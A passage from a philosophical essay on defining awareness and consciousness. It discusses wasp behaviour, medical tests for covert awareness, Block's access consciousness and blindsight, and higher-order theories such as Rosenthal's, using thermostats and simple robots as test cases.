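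Later experiments gave mixed results. In the largest that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, which puts them in position to pull the prey in. Brockmann thought that going back in was an adaptive response to prey that easily gets stuck.

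The story therefore describes wasps poorly. But breaking the loop wouldn't be much evidence of awareness, since a program could do it by storing one more number. The program would count how often the prey had moved and follow the rule "after five times, drag it straight in". The count is part of *s* in the equations above, and the rule is as fixed as the thermostat's.

A stricter test is whether the animal finds a new solution. One of Teschner's wasps was working on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned round. But programs that learn by trial and error can also find routines that nobody gave them, even if they store only estimates of how good each action has been, called cached values.

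Creatures that most people consider conscious can also behave inflexibly. Gärdenfors writes that a squirrel keeps gathering food until the urge passes, even after someone has filled its stores. A person with a compulsion may check a locked door forty times in an evening and be painfully aware of doing it.

### Too weak or too strong

The difficulties with these proposals suggest a general argument against defining awareness by a kind of processing:

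1. Any such definition sets a standard, which may be weak or strong.
2. If the standard is weak, trivial machines meet it, and hardly anyone believes that they are aware.
3. If it is strong, some infants or animals fail it, and most people believe that they are aware.
4. Someone can look for a standard in between, but the only way to tell whether it is in the right place is to check it against a prior view of who is aware.
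5. The definition therefore can't settle who is aware in cases where people's prior views differ.

The second premise has some support from biology. Matthen, in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, points out that all living things adapt their behaviour to their surroundings and have sensory capacities for this. If being conscious just means being able to sense and respond, plants and bacteria are conscious. Artiga (2026) describes a similar objection to theories of representation, called trivialization, which is that they apply to far too much. Even a somewhat stronger standard may include more than people expect. American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* (2019) describes signs of complex self-awareness in bees and raises the question of where the widening will end.

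Burge's criticism of other philosophers illustrates the third premise. He reads Peter Strawson as holding that one can represent a particular object only if one accepts general principles for when something counts as the same object over time. Burge objects that such views demand too much intellect, and that if they were true, children and non-human animals could not perceive their surroundings.

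The fourth premise is the most doubtful. People often develop a measure from clear cases and then apply it to unclear ones. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but people later used them to correct that sense. A standard for awareness could likewise start from clear cases, since almost everyone agrees that awake adults are aware and stones aren't. But too many standards fit those cases. Adults have constancies, detached representations and flexible habits, and stones have none of these, so the clear cases don't show which of the three matters for a bee. Different thermometers agreed closely even in cases nobody had used to calibrate them, whereas the standards for awareness give different results for the bee, the snake and the robot vacuum cleaner.

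A standard can also be independent of who is conscious. According to *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, Burge relies on perceptual psychology to claim that infants and many animals perceive. He asks which explanations need the idea of accuracy, and anyone can check his answer without first deciding whether bees feel anything. This answers the fourth premise for perception. But Burge denies that perception and consciousness go together, so his standard can't be used to tell what is conscious without a further argument.

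Another reply is to accept the argument but deny that it makes the distinctions worthless. Differences of degree in processing can be real and important even if none of them marks where consciousness begins. A system that stores one bit can't learn a route, and a system without colour constancy will confuse ripe fruit with unripe fruit as the light changes. Whether a snake can remember which hole a mouse went into can affect whether the mouse survives. Researchers can test each of these abilities by experiment, and people who disagree about whether the snake is conscious can still agree on the results.

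## Awareness of surroundings as the use of information

Doctors, engineers and philosophers have each defined awareness for their own purposes. All of them look at what a person or machine does with information, but they classify some cases differently.

### Wakefulness and awareness in medicine

In its guidelines on prolonged disorders of consciousness, the Royal College of Physicians (2020) treats consciousness as a combination of wakefulness and awareness. Patients are awake if their eyes are open and they have some degree of motor arousal. They are aware if they have, or are able to have, "experience of any kind". Someone in a coma is neither awake nor aware. Someone in a vegetative state wakes and sleeps, and may grimace, grunt or shed tears, but shows no sign of awareness. Someone in a minimally conscious state shows clear but inconsistent signs of awareness.

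The definition of awareness isn't circular, but it helps only a reader who already understands "experience", and it doesn't tell a doctor what to look for. According to the College, no single clinical sign or laboratory test reveals awareness, so doctors have to infer it from a range of behaviour. A patient in a vegetative state may smile for no apparent reason, but smiling specifically at a friend's arrival is incompatible with that state. Following a moving object with the eyes counts as evidence of awareness if it is sustained, but proves little if it lasts only a second or two.

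If these signs defined awareness, a camera that keeps a moving face in the frame would be aware. Doctors can ignore this problem because their patients are human, and in healthy people such behaviour usually goes with experience. Following a spoken command is stronger evidence, since the patient has to hear, understand and act on the words. But it would also be a poor definition, because a phone's voice assistant would count as aware and a person whose injury has destroyed their understanding of language would not, even if they could still see and feel.

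### Commands that patients follow without moving

Some patients may understand a command but be unable to carry it out. To find them, researchers ask patients to imagine an action, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. They then look for a response in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

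*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent study, reported results for 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI or EEG. Nearly half of those 60 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, which means doctors had judged them unaware from their behaviour.

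The same fMRI and EEG tests detected command-following in only 43 (38 per cent) of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside. Bodien and colleagues suggest that keeping up an imagined action for minutes takes more memory and concentration than obeying one bedside command. They also chose their methods to avoid false positives, at the risk of missing real responses. A patient who shows no response may therefore still be aware. The share of unresponsive patients with a hidden response ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks, so the overall figure of 25 per cent may not hold elsewhere.

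Some of the positive results may also be wrong. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no command. Seven analyses classed between 0 and 6.9 per cent of the patients as following commands, but the other three classed 14 to 23 per cent that way. The worst treated several estimates from the same command as independent evidence. Correcting this error cut its false positives in a new group of patients from 22.9 to 0.8 per cent, and the corrected analysis still detected 93.4 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting. It rarely distinguished one imagined movement from another, though, so a positive result may show only that the patient was engaged in some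 task.

Some of the centres in the study by Bodien and colleagues used an EEG comparison of the same general kind as that analysis. It is unknown how many of the study's 60 positive patients would still test positive after a recheck, but 11 of them were tested only with fMRI, to which the criticism doesn't apply.

A response that the patient can use would be better evidence of awareness than a single positive test. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes unresponsive patients in intensive care who could control a computer tone through their EEG. This ability might eventually let them communicate with doctors and relatives.

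Specialists have disagreed about what to call these patients. Bodien and colleagues use "cognitive motor dissociation", which describes a mismatch between thinking and moving. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, a survey of 96 experts, the panel preferred "covert awareness". If awareness means experience, as it does for the Royal College, that name presupposes that these patients experience something. That conclusion seems right for anyone who really does imagine playing tennis on request, but it rests on the patient's likeness to other people, and the same command-following in a voice assistant would support it far less.

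### Situation awareness

Engineers often need to know whether a pilot has noticed what matters, but not what it feels like to notice it. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley described "situation awareness", which *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) summarises as perceiving the relevant features of one's surroundings, interpreting their significance and anticipating how they may change.

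Suppose a pilot sees another aircraft 12 kilometres ahead, realises that the two are on a collision course and closing at 400 metres per second, and expects them to meet in 30 seconds. The pilot has done all three things, and so has a collision-warning computer that picks up the other aircraft's signal, works out the closing speed from two successive positions, and divides the distance by the speed. "Perceiving" and "interpreting" are mental words, but one could replace them with descriptions of registering and calculating, as in the computer's case, so the definition need not be circular.

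Meertens and colleagues propose a broader definition, meant for comparing artificial systems. They define awareness as a set of abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. They leave consciousness out mainly for practical reasons. Researchers disagree about what consciousness is, which theory of it is right and how to apply any theory beyond humans. They may not settle this before people have to decide how far to rely on a particular machine. People also tend to think of consciousness as either present or absent, which makes it a poor scale for comparing machines that are good at different things. Finally, designers start with a job they want a machine to do, so they can ask what the machine needs for that job.

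Meertens and colleagues leave out a unified subject because it is often unclear what the subject would be. In a swarm of firefighting drones, each drone might register only the heat around it while the swarm surrounds the fire. An engineer would learn little about what the swarm can do by examining one drone. Meertens and colleagues want to assess the drone or the swarm without first deciding whether the swarm counts as a single thing. Aviation researchers already do something similar when they study how well a crew maintains a shared understanding of a flight, without supposing that the crew has a mind of its own.

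To keep this definition from being circular, we can define "goal" without requiring that anyone consciously want something. A system has a goal if it tends to reach the same result from different starting points and corrects for disturbances on the way. The thermostat described earlier therefore has the goal of keeping the room between about 19 and 21 degrees. It takes in the temperature, stores one bit and uses both to control the heating, so it is aware.

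That result would defeat a definition meant to separate aware things from unaware ones, but Meertens and colleagues mean theirs to compare systems along several dimensions, and a thermostat would score close to zero on all of them. The thermostat matters more to researchers who try to estimate consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a thermostat and a human being as the two basic checks on its method for estimating how likely a system is to be conscious.

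The word "awareness" is harder to defend. Meertens and colleagues prefer it to "access consciousness" because it avoids disputes about consciousness and the public can understand it. But dictionaries define "aware" as "conscious", and doctors use "awareness" to mean experience. A newspaper reader who learns that a delivery robot is aware of pedestrians may well conclude that the robot experiences something, and the new definition was meant to prevent such premature conclusions.

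### Access consciousness

A more demanding definition comes from Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, which appeared in print the following year. Block distinguishes experience, which he says he can't define without a circle, from access consciousness, which he defines by what information is ready to do. A mental state is access-conscious if, because one is in that state, a representation of its content meets three conditions:

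1. It is poised for use as a premise in reasoning.
2. It is poised for the rational control of action.
3. It is poised for the rational control of speech.

Suppose someone sees a wasp on the rim of their glass. They can reason that drinking from the glass would be risky because wasps sting, put the glass down, and warn a friend. All three conditions hold, so their seeing the wasp is access-conscious.

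Block considers the three conditions sufficient together, but he doesn't think the third is necessary, because he wants his definition to allow chimpanzees to have access-conscious states. He gives the third condition the least weight, even though what people say is often the best practical guide to what they have access to. Lewis's method left open this kind of decision about which platitudes are compulsory.

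The philosopher David Chalmers uses "awareness" in a very similar way, to mean information that is directly available for controlling a wide range of behaviour, including speech. He reserves "consciousness" for experience. His definition of awareness, like the previous one, describes a causal role without referring to experience.

In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a mechanism that could fill this role. In his global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and a representation becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the other processes. One process might register the wasp's stripes, and the broadcast would let others use that information to plan a movement or choose a word. A computer program can work similarly if all its routines read from one shared area of memory. Chandaria and colleagues list the theory among the competing accounts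 of what consciousness itself depends on. But one can accept that the workspace explains access and leave open whether it explains experience.

### What "poised" requires

Almost any belief disposes its owner to do something, even while the belief isn't conscious. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar points out in *In Praise of Poise* that this is why Block needs the stronger word "poised". Block explained that to be poised to attack is to be on the verge of attacking.

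Even so, being poised may not be enough to make a thought conscious. Burge described someone who is imagining a rainy night in Salisbury while also thinking unconsciously about philosophy. The philosophical thoughts are fully available for reasoning and could become conscious at any moment. If this can happen, a thought can be poised without being conscious in any sense.

Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies raised a related worry about why a pain in the leg is ready to guide speech and action. Something about the pain should explain this, and they suggested that the obvious answer is that the pain is an experience. That may be true, but anyone who hopes to define awareness without mentioning experience cannot include it in the definition.

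Block gave up "poised" within a couple of years and defined access by global broadcasting instead. Stoljar thinks this doesn't help. If a broadcast representation only has to be *free* for use, the unconscious philosophy may qualify, as before. It may also qualify if the representation has to be *in* use, because people sometimes work on a problem for weeks without noticing until the solution comes to them, and their minds must have been using the relevant thoughts in the meantime.

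Someone might also defend the original definition by saying that the philosophical thoughts are "poised" in one sense of the word but not in the sense required for access consciousness. Stoljar rejects this as empty, because the definition would then amount to saying that a state is access-conscious if it is ready for use in the way access-conscious states are.

His own solution is that a state is access-conscious if it is poised *because* the person attends to its content. The person in Burge's example attends to the rain in Salisbury and not to the philosophy, so only the state about the rain is access-conscious.

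Whether this is circular depends on what attention is. Some philosophers think that one kind of attention is itself a form of experience. Stoljar replies that attending to something involves experience only if the underlying state does, so attending to a belief about politics may not involve experience even if attending to a book one sees does. He doesn't try to define attention, but he says that attending to what they see or believe makes people more likely to do what they were already disposed to do. That effect could serve as a platitude in Lewis's method, with a variable in place of "attention". A program that gives some stored items higher priority would then have a state of roughly this kind.

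### Whose access?

Information also has to be available to someone. Block discusses people who, under hypnosis, report no pain from an arm in cold water, although their heart rate and blood pressure rise as they would if it hurt. Apparently, a hypnotist who addresses a "hidden part" of such a person can sometimes get a report of excruciating pain. Block calls this evidence flaky, but it shows that the definition leaves open how many subjects there are. If two subjects share the body, the hidden one has access to the pain. If there is only one person, that person is in pain without having access to it. The reports and the heart rate do not show which description is right.

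The definition would be circular if "subject" meant a conscious being. A functional alternative counts processes as one subject if they share information freely and control behaviour together. A swarm of drones in constant radio contact might then be a single subject, and the two "parts" of a hypnotised person might be two. This rule isn't circular, but its results are odd enough to explain why Meertens and colleagues prefer to do without a subject.

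The hypnosis case would be an example of experience without access, which Block thinks is possible. He also imagines an animal that has lost its centres of reasoning and rational control to brain damage but still has experiences. A patient could conceivably be in the same position, and would then be unable to follow any command, at the bedside or in the scanner, but could still feel pain.

### Blindsight

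Damage to the primary visual cortex typically leaves blind areas in the visual field. Patients say they saw nothing when an experimenter flashes a stimulus in one of these areas, but some can still guess correctly about the stimulus. When Block summarised the evidence in 1994, researchers had found patients who could judge motion and location, tell a vertical grating from a horizontal one, distinguish some simple shapes, and adjust a hand to grasp an object that they said they couldn't see. There were also some signs that they could tell colours apart.

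If a patient guesses whether each of 100 flashed letters is an X or an O and gets 80 right, the patient's brain must have information about the letters, because random guessing would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. Blindsight also differs from weak ordinary vision, which picks up the finest detail where a person is looking, while in blindsight detail improves further away. One patient, DB, could in some circumstances detect finer detail in parts of his blind field than in his sighted field.

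Blindsight patients can't use information from their blind field on their own initiative. Someone has to tell them to guess and offer a small set of options. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Block acknowledges that this example takes some liberties, because blindsight patients don't seem to perceive shapes well enough to pick out a glass.

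Block borrows a model from the psychologist Daniel Schacter to sketch how this might work. In this model, a specialised system for spatial information detects that a line is vertical. It would normally pass this information through a system for experience to an executive system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. The injury has cut that route, but a direct connection to the patient's responses remains, which makes the patient more likely to answer "vertical" when they have to choose. Block stresses that the model is speculative and certainly too simple.

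The patient is aware of the line to some degree under the definition in *Just aware enough*, since the brain processes the information and the patient uses it to answer correctly. The patient's visual state is not access-conscious under Block's definition, which includes the word "rational" specifically to exclude such guesses. Block says there is no right or wrong about where to set the limit, since access comes in many degrees and kinds, and that he set it where his argument needed it.

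Information controls action rationally if it can combine with the person's other beliefs and desires to select an action that would satisfy those desires if the information were true. The definition would be circular if "rational" meant "in the way that people use what they consciously see", but this condition does not mention experience. Someone who sees a vertical line can use that information to win a bet, straighten a picture or answer a question that nobody had planned to ask, whereas the blindsight patient can use it only to pick one of the experimenter's options. A machine that could plan for many different goals might also meet the condition.

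### The superblindsighter

Block then imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself. Nobody tells this "superblindsighter" to guess or gives him any options. The information simply comes to him, as some people just know the time or which way is north. He says he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field although he doesn't see it, whereas he knows about a line in his sighted field by seeing it.

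If we take the superblindsighter at his word, he has access to the line without any visual experience of it. He may well experience *thinking* that the line is there, but Block's claim is about the state of his visual system that causes the thought. Block calls him a very limited partial zombie, since he lacks experience of only part of the information from his visual system, while a full zombie would have no experience at all.

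Block's definition also excludes access that a state has only by causing a second state. Ordinary blindsight patients may hear themselves say "vertical", come to believe it and reason from that belief, and Block doesn't want this to make the original visual state access-conscious. But the superblindsighter's visual state also seems to guide his reasoning only by causing a thought. Block could answer that ordinary seeing does much the same when it leads to a belief, but he would then need another way to distinguish the superblindsighter from a patient who overhears his own guess. He admits that he has no analysis of "in virtue of", the phrase his definition relies on to make this distinction.

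### Does experience make information usable?

Marcel and several others inferred from the thirsty patient that a function of consciousness is to make information usable, because the patient isn't conscious of the glass and doesn't use the information about it. Block objects that this argument shifts between two meanings of "consciousness", experience and access. The patient lacks both. The lack of access is enough to explain why the patient doesn't reach for the glass, because access is the availability of information for reasoning and action. It doesn't follow that experience has the same function.

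Block makes a similar objection to the philosopher John Searle. Searle discussed epileptic patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano mechanically during a seizure. He called them totally unconscious and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. The patients had clearly lost the ability to plan and make new decisions, but one of them threaded his way through a crowd, and Block sees no reason to assume that he had no visual experience of the people he avoided.

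Inferring a thing's function from what happens when it is damaged is risky. In a story that Block retells, Martians want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for, so they vaporise it. The pipes spurt, everyone comes out to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

Experience could still have a function. Block accepts that a lack of experience might cause the lack of access, and calls this a bold hypothesis rather than a fallacy. Experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer, which carries out that machine's calculations even if an electrical computer could do the same ones without water. He is also struck that superblindsight doesn't seem to exist. Training had produced results that looked a little like it, but he found no actual case when he followed them up. In real people, then, experience and access may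 be closely linked, or even the same thing.

The real cases closest to superblindsight are also less clear than the imagined one. A patient called GY sometimes knew that a stimulus was present though he said he saw nothing, but he seemed to have some kind of sensation. A monkey called Helen, who had lost nearly all her visual cortex, could act on visual information without prompting, but she may have had some ordinary sight left. A critic could therefore suspect that anyone who met Block's description would have some experience of the line, perhaps too faint or too unlike normal sight for him to call it seeing. This is possible, but without separate evidence for it, the critic is assuming that access always brings experience.

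Burge allows that a particular thought can be conscious without including any experience, but he believes that the thinker must have some experience. The superblindsighter meets this condition because he sees normally in the rest of his visual field. A machine with no experience would not meet it, however well it used its information. But Burge admits, "I do not know how to defend this view", and adding his condition to the definition would again make access depend on experience.

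Functionalists, who think that experience is a matter of causal role, can reply instead that the superblindsighter's access is only mediocre and that experience is access of much higher quality. He would then lack both experience and the kind of access that constitutes it, so he wouldn't be a counterexample to their view. Block regards this disagreement as merely verbal. He set the standard for access above the poor access of real blindsight patients but below the very good access of ordinary sight, partly so that functionalists could agree that someone might meet it without experience.

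The reply does limit what the example proves, because the superblindsighter knows only about a line or a letter, which is far less than sight provides. He doesn't show that *all* the access involved in seeing could occur without experience. To show that, Block would need what he calls a super-duper-blindsighter, whose blind field works exactly as well as his sighted one. Block thinks such a person is possible, while Dennett, as Block reports, would call the idea incoherent. Even he would differ functionally from someone with normal sight in one respect, because he would still believe that he sees nothing in his blind field. A functionalist can argue that this belief is mistaken, or that whatever produces it is the difference between seeing and not seeing.

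## Awareness of one's own mental states

Block's super-duper-blindsighter lacks the belief that he sees, and some philosophers think this kind of difference separates consciousness from stimulus processing. On their view, people can take in and use information about the world without consciousness, and that information becomes conscious only when they are also aware of their own seeing, hearing or thinking. Awareness of one's own mental states is called higher-order awareness.

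### Locke and the absent-minded driver

In 1689 Locke defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind". He was arguing against philosophers who held that the soul thinks all the time, even in dreamless sleep. Locke replied that nobody can think without being conscious of it, just as nobody can be hungry without feeling it. He saw no reason to suppose that a man had been thinking in his sleep if he could report no thoughts when woken.

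Locke therefore took every mental state to be conscious, so he didn't use his definition to explain how conscious states differ from unconscious ones. For this reason, Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, doesn't count it as an early version of the modern theories. He credits Leibniz with an early version instead, because Leibniz accepted that some perceptions are unconscious and held that a further awareness, "apperception", makes others conscious.

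The best-known modern example comes from Armstrong's 1968 book, which Stoljar quotes in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*. After many miles on a monotonous road, a driver "comes to" and realises he has been driving without any consciousness of it. He has kept the car on the road, and perhaps changed gear or braked. He must have seen the road, or he would have crashed. Armstrong concluded that the driver had not been aware of seeing it.

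The driver illustrates Armstrong's idea well but is weak evidence for it. Stoljar objects that the driver wasn't attending to the road or the gears either, so what he lacked may have been attention to the world. He may also have seen the road consciously and forgotten it at once. In Gallagher and Zahavi's version, a commuter thinks about the day's meetings all the way home and then can hardly remember the trip, which describes a failure of memory. A questionnaire study presented at the conference *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2006) found that such lapses happen mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes. It also described a view, based on Dennett's, that no fact settles whether the driving was conscious at the time, and people only decide afterwards.

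Armstrong thought of this awareness as an inner sense. In his chapter *Introspection*, he compares it to perception, which he takes to be getting information or misinformation. Someone can mistake their fear for anger, just as they can mistake a bush for a bear. If mental states are brain states, introspection is a process in which the brain scans itself.

### Rosenthal's theory

Rosenthal replaces the inner sense with a thought. His theory has four steps:

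1. A mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it.
2. This awareness must seem direct to the person.
3. It consists in having a thought that one is in that state, such as "I am seeing red".
4. The thought is separate from the state it is about, and is usually not conscious itself.

Most people would accept the first step. If someone could be in pain while completely unaware of it, we would not call the pain conscious. The second step accounts for the fact that people can learn about their own minds from others. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) gives the example of a person whose trusted friend tells them that they are jealous. The person may believe the friend, and so become aware of the jealousy, without the jealousy becoming conscious.

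Rosenthal thinks we become aware of our mental states through thoughts rather than inner perceptions, because we have no sense organ for our own minds. Perceiving also involves sensory qualities, such as colours and smells, and looking inward doesn't seem to add any to those of the experience itself.

On this theory, the absent-minded driver sees a bend and steers round it but has no thought that he is seeing a bend. When he comes to, he starts to have such thoughts, though he needn't notice them. If he does notice one, he is introspecting, which Rosenthal explains by a third-order thought about the second-order one. Marchesi (2021), in *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory*, puts the central claim in a single line, where S is a person and M a mental state:

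S's M is conscious ↔ S has a thought to the effect that S is in M

### Whether "aware" makes the theory circular

The theory explains "conscious" in terms of "aware", which dictionaries define in terms of "conscious", so the explanation can seem circular. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that "conscious" has two uses. A person can be conscious *of* something, such as a wasp, while a mental state, such as seeing the wasp, is either conscious or not. The theory explains what makes a state conscious in terms of what the person is conscious of.

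This helps only if someone can be conscious of a thing without being in a conscious state. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, offer subliminal perception as an example. They ask how a subliminal stimulus could affect what people do if it did not make them aware of it. But temperature affects a thermostat without making it aware of anything. Most people would also say that a subliminal word affects them without their being aware of it, so the reply stretches the ordinary meaning of "aware".

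Rosenthal's theory can be stated without the word. Marchesi's formulation uses only "thought" and "is in M", and he sets out what must be true for it not to be circular. Being conscious must not be part of the meaning of "mental state" or "thought". Locke would have rejected both conditions. It must also be possible to say what a thought is without mentioning consciousness, perhaps by saying that it is about something. John Searle would object to this because he holds that having a mind presupposes consciousness. If he is right, the theory is circular.

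The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued that the theory is circular even if mental states merely *can* be conscious, since the concepts of a mental state and of consciousness would still be connected. Marchesi answers that every bachelor could become head of Apple, but nobody needs the concept of Apple to understand "bachelor".

The requirement that the awareness seem direct can put the word "conscious" back into the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal takes the requirement to exclude only thoughts that come from *conscious* inference. The definition could instead exclude thoughts that the person takes to rest on inference or on what someone else said. For example, if a jealous person thinks "I am jealous" and also thinks "my friend told me so", the jealousy doesn't qualify. This version of the requirement mentions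 only thoughts and what they are about.

Rosenthal treats only the first step of the theory as a definition of "conscious state". He treats the rest as a hypothesis to be judged by what it explains.

### Why the thoughts do not go on for ever

If the thought "I am seeing red" had to be conscious, it would need another thought about it, which would need yet another, without end. The fourth step prevents this by letting the thought be unconscious. Armstrong's version stops in a similar way, because a finite mind must have an "unscanned scanner" somewhere, even though a further scanner could always scan it.

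The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought that this leaves something unexplained. Someone who is consciously thinking about Vienna has excellent evidence that the thought is conscious, and he didn't see how they could have that evidence if an unconscious thought is what makes the first one conscious. Marchesi replies that the higher-order thought is only "I am thinking about Vienna". Since that thought isn't about consciousness, it gives the person evidence, at most, that they are thinking about Vienna. This seems right, since a small child can complain of toothache without having any idea of a conscious state.

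### Rocks and livers

Goldman asked why thinking about a perception should make it conscious, when thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. One answer is that a rock isn't a mental state, so it isn't the sort of thing a thought could make conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that the thought has to be about oneself as being in a state, and it's unclear what being in a "rock state" would mean.

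The liver is a harder case. A person can think "I am metabolising bilirubin" and be right without the liver's state becoming conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that people aren't built to have such thoughts directly. But suppose a surgeon fits an implant that gives a patient accurate thoughts about their bilirubin, with no apparent inference. Few people would say that the patient's liver was now conscious or in a conscious state. The theory can exclude the liver by applying only to mental states, but it then needs an account of "mental" that doesn't mention consciousness.

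A better answer is that becoming conscious does not change a state at all. Rosenthal says that consciousness consists in how our mental lives appear to us. A perception would then become conscious without changing, just as a rock does not change when someone notices it.

On Rosenthal's theory, higher-order thoughts have to explain why seeing red feels like anything. He appeals to wine tasting, where people who learn new words for flavours begin to taste differences they had missed. If new concepts can change what an experience is like, he argues, then higher-order thoughts may be the reason it is like anything at all. One reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that words such as "oaky" describe the wine, so the taster may only have learned to perceive wine better. Rosenthal's conclusion also goes well beyond his example, because something can refine an experience without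 being able to produce one.

### Pain without a working nerve

A higher-order thought may also be about a state that doesn't exist. Rosenthal cites dental patients who report pain under the drill even though the relevant nerves are completely destroyed. Their fear, together with the noise and vibration, seems to make them think they are in pain. Once the dentist stops, explains that the nerves are dead, and resumes drilling, they feel only the vibration and hear the noise.

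Rosenthal thinks that merely thinking they are in pain is enough for these patients to be in conscious pain. Critics reply that expecting pain might produce real pain, as a reverse placebo effect, in which case the thought would be about an actual pain. Block adds that a mere thought that one is in pain should not be awful in the way pain is.

If the thought is enough by itself, the patient has a conscious pain even though there is no pain that could be conscious. Some supporters avoid this oddity by saying that consciousness belongs to the person, not to the state. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro requires both the thought and the state, so a patient who has the thought without the pain has no conscious pain. Gennaro then has to say that the patient's report is wrong or that some other state explains it. Neither version is circular, but to choose between them one would want to know what the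 patient feels, which the theory was supposed to explain.

Rosenthal points out that his theory doesn't predict that empty thoughts ever occur, and that one could stipulate that they don't. That stipulation would exclude the dental patients without explaining what is happening to them. He also thinks that people misrepresent their own states. In change blindness experiments, for example, a person may seem to see an object as it was before a change, even though their visual system has registered the new version.

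### Self-awareness without a second state

A hungry newborn baby probably doesn't think "I am hungry", and researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as experiences. If consciousness requires such thoughts, many animals and infants may have no conscious states. Gennaro replies that the thoughts can be simple, and that many animals represent mental states. He cites crows and scrub jays, which come back alone to move food that other animals have seen them hide. But a concept of seeing so simple that it only tracks where someone's eyes are pointing isn't a concept of a mental state.

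Phenomenologists, who try to describe experience as it is for the person having it, look for a kind of self-awareness that doesn't require thinking about one's own mental states. In *Defining consciousness*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher suggests that we stop debating the definition and instead describe what experiences have in common. He describes consciousness as directed at something, having a felt character, and including a non-reflective awareness of oneself. A person absorbed in putting together a bookcase isn't thinking about their own seeing, but on this view they are still aware of it as theirs simply by having the experience.

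Gennaro uses the bookcase example to argue the opposite, because he doubts that someone so absorbed has any awareness of themselves. Each side reports what it finds in experience, and there is no obvious way to settle the disagreement. Asking the person what they are doing doesn't help, because an unconscious higher-order thought would explain their immediate answer equally well.

Gallagher's description would be circular as a definition, because "felt character" is another term for experience, and the non-reflective awareness is hard to explain except as the way an experience is present to whoever has it. Gallagher can accept this, since he set out to describe consciousness, not define it. His description is also more informative than a synonym because it could be wrong. For example, some people with schizophrenia report that some thoughts in their minds are not their own, which seems to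 count against the claim that every experience includes a sense of being one's own. A defender could answer that these patients still experience the thoughts as occurring in *their* minds and deny only that they produced them.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel developed a similar idea into something closer to a definition, proposing that a conscious state represents itself as well as whatever else it is about. Self-representation is easy, although Armstrong had ruled it out for mental states, saying that a mental state can no more be aware of itself than a man can eat himself up. The sentence "This sentence contains five words" represents itself, and so does a line in a thermostat's log that records both the temperature and its own line number. Kriegel therefore also requires a real psychological process to integrate the state's representation of itself with its representation of other things,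 so that the whole state has effects that the parts would not have had separately.

### Programs that monitor themselves

The three-switch robot from the umbrella example could have a fourth switch that turns on whenever the first one does. The first switch registers rain, and the fourth registers that the robot is registering rain. Nothing monitors the fourth switch, so there is no regress. If the fourth switch being on counts as the thought "I am seeing rain", the robot sees the rain consciously.

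Hardly anyone would accept that, so a higher-order theory needs a criterion for which monitoring counts. That criterion can't include every state that implicitly carries information about another. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that implicit self-representation might be enough for animals. But an animal's drinking implicitly represents its thirst, and by that standard the robot would qualify even without the fourth switch.

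Armstrong's argument that people need introspection doesn't identify the right kind of introspection either. He claimed that people can direct their thinking only if they are aware of it, since someone doing a sum in their head has to know what stage they have reached. Stoljar replies that each step only has to depend on the one before. To multiply 17 by 6, a person can work out 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 42, and add the results. They need to remember 60, but not to be aware that they are remembering it. A pocket calculator stores intermediate results without keeping any record that it is doing so.

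Rosenthal denies that monitoring alone is the awareness he means. He infers that when a solution comes to someone unexpectedly, something had been checking the steps for relevance while the person was unaware of them. Rosenthal and Weisberg add that people sometimes sincerely report mental states they were not in. In those cases the higher-order thought isn't tracking anything.

The theory could instead require a real thought, meaning a state the system can combine with others in reasoning. That line may be hard to draw, and according to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, the distinction between thoughts and perceptions may not be deep. But suppose the robot's camera also registers rain whenever a lawn sprinkler wets the lens. The robot could store "my camera registers rain" separately from "it is raining", compare both with a weather report, and learn to discount its camera on mornings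 when the sprinkler is on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one benefit of higher-order thoughts is the ability to tell how things seem from how they are, and a fairly short program could provide this much of that ability. If Rosenthal counted the robot's record as a thought about itself, he would have to say that the robot sees the rain consciously, because none of his four steps requires a living brain.

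## Tracking time, representing time and experiencing time

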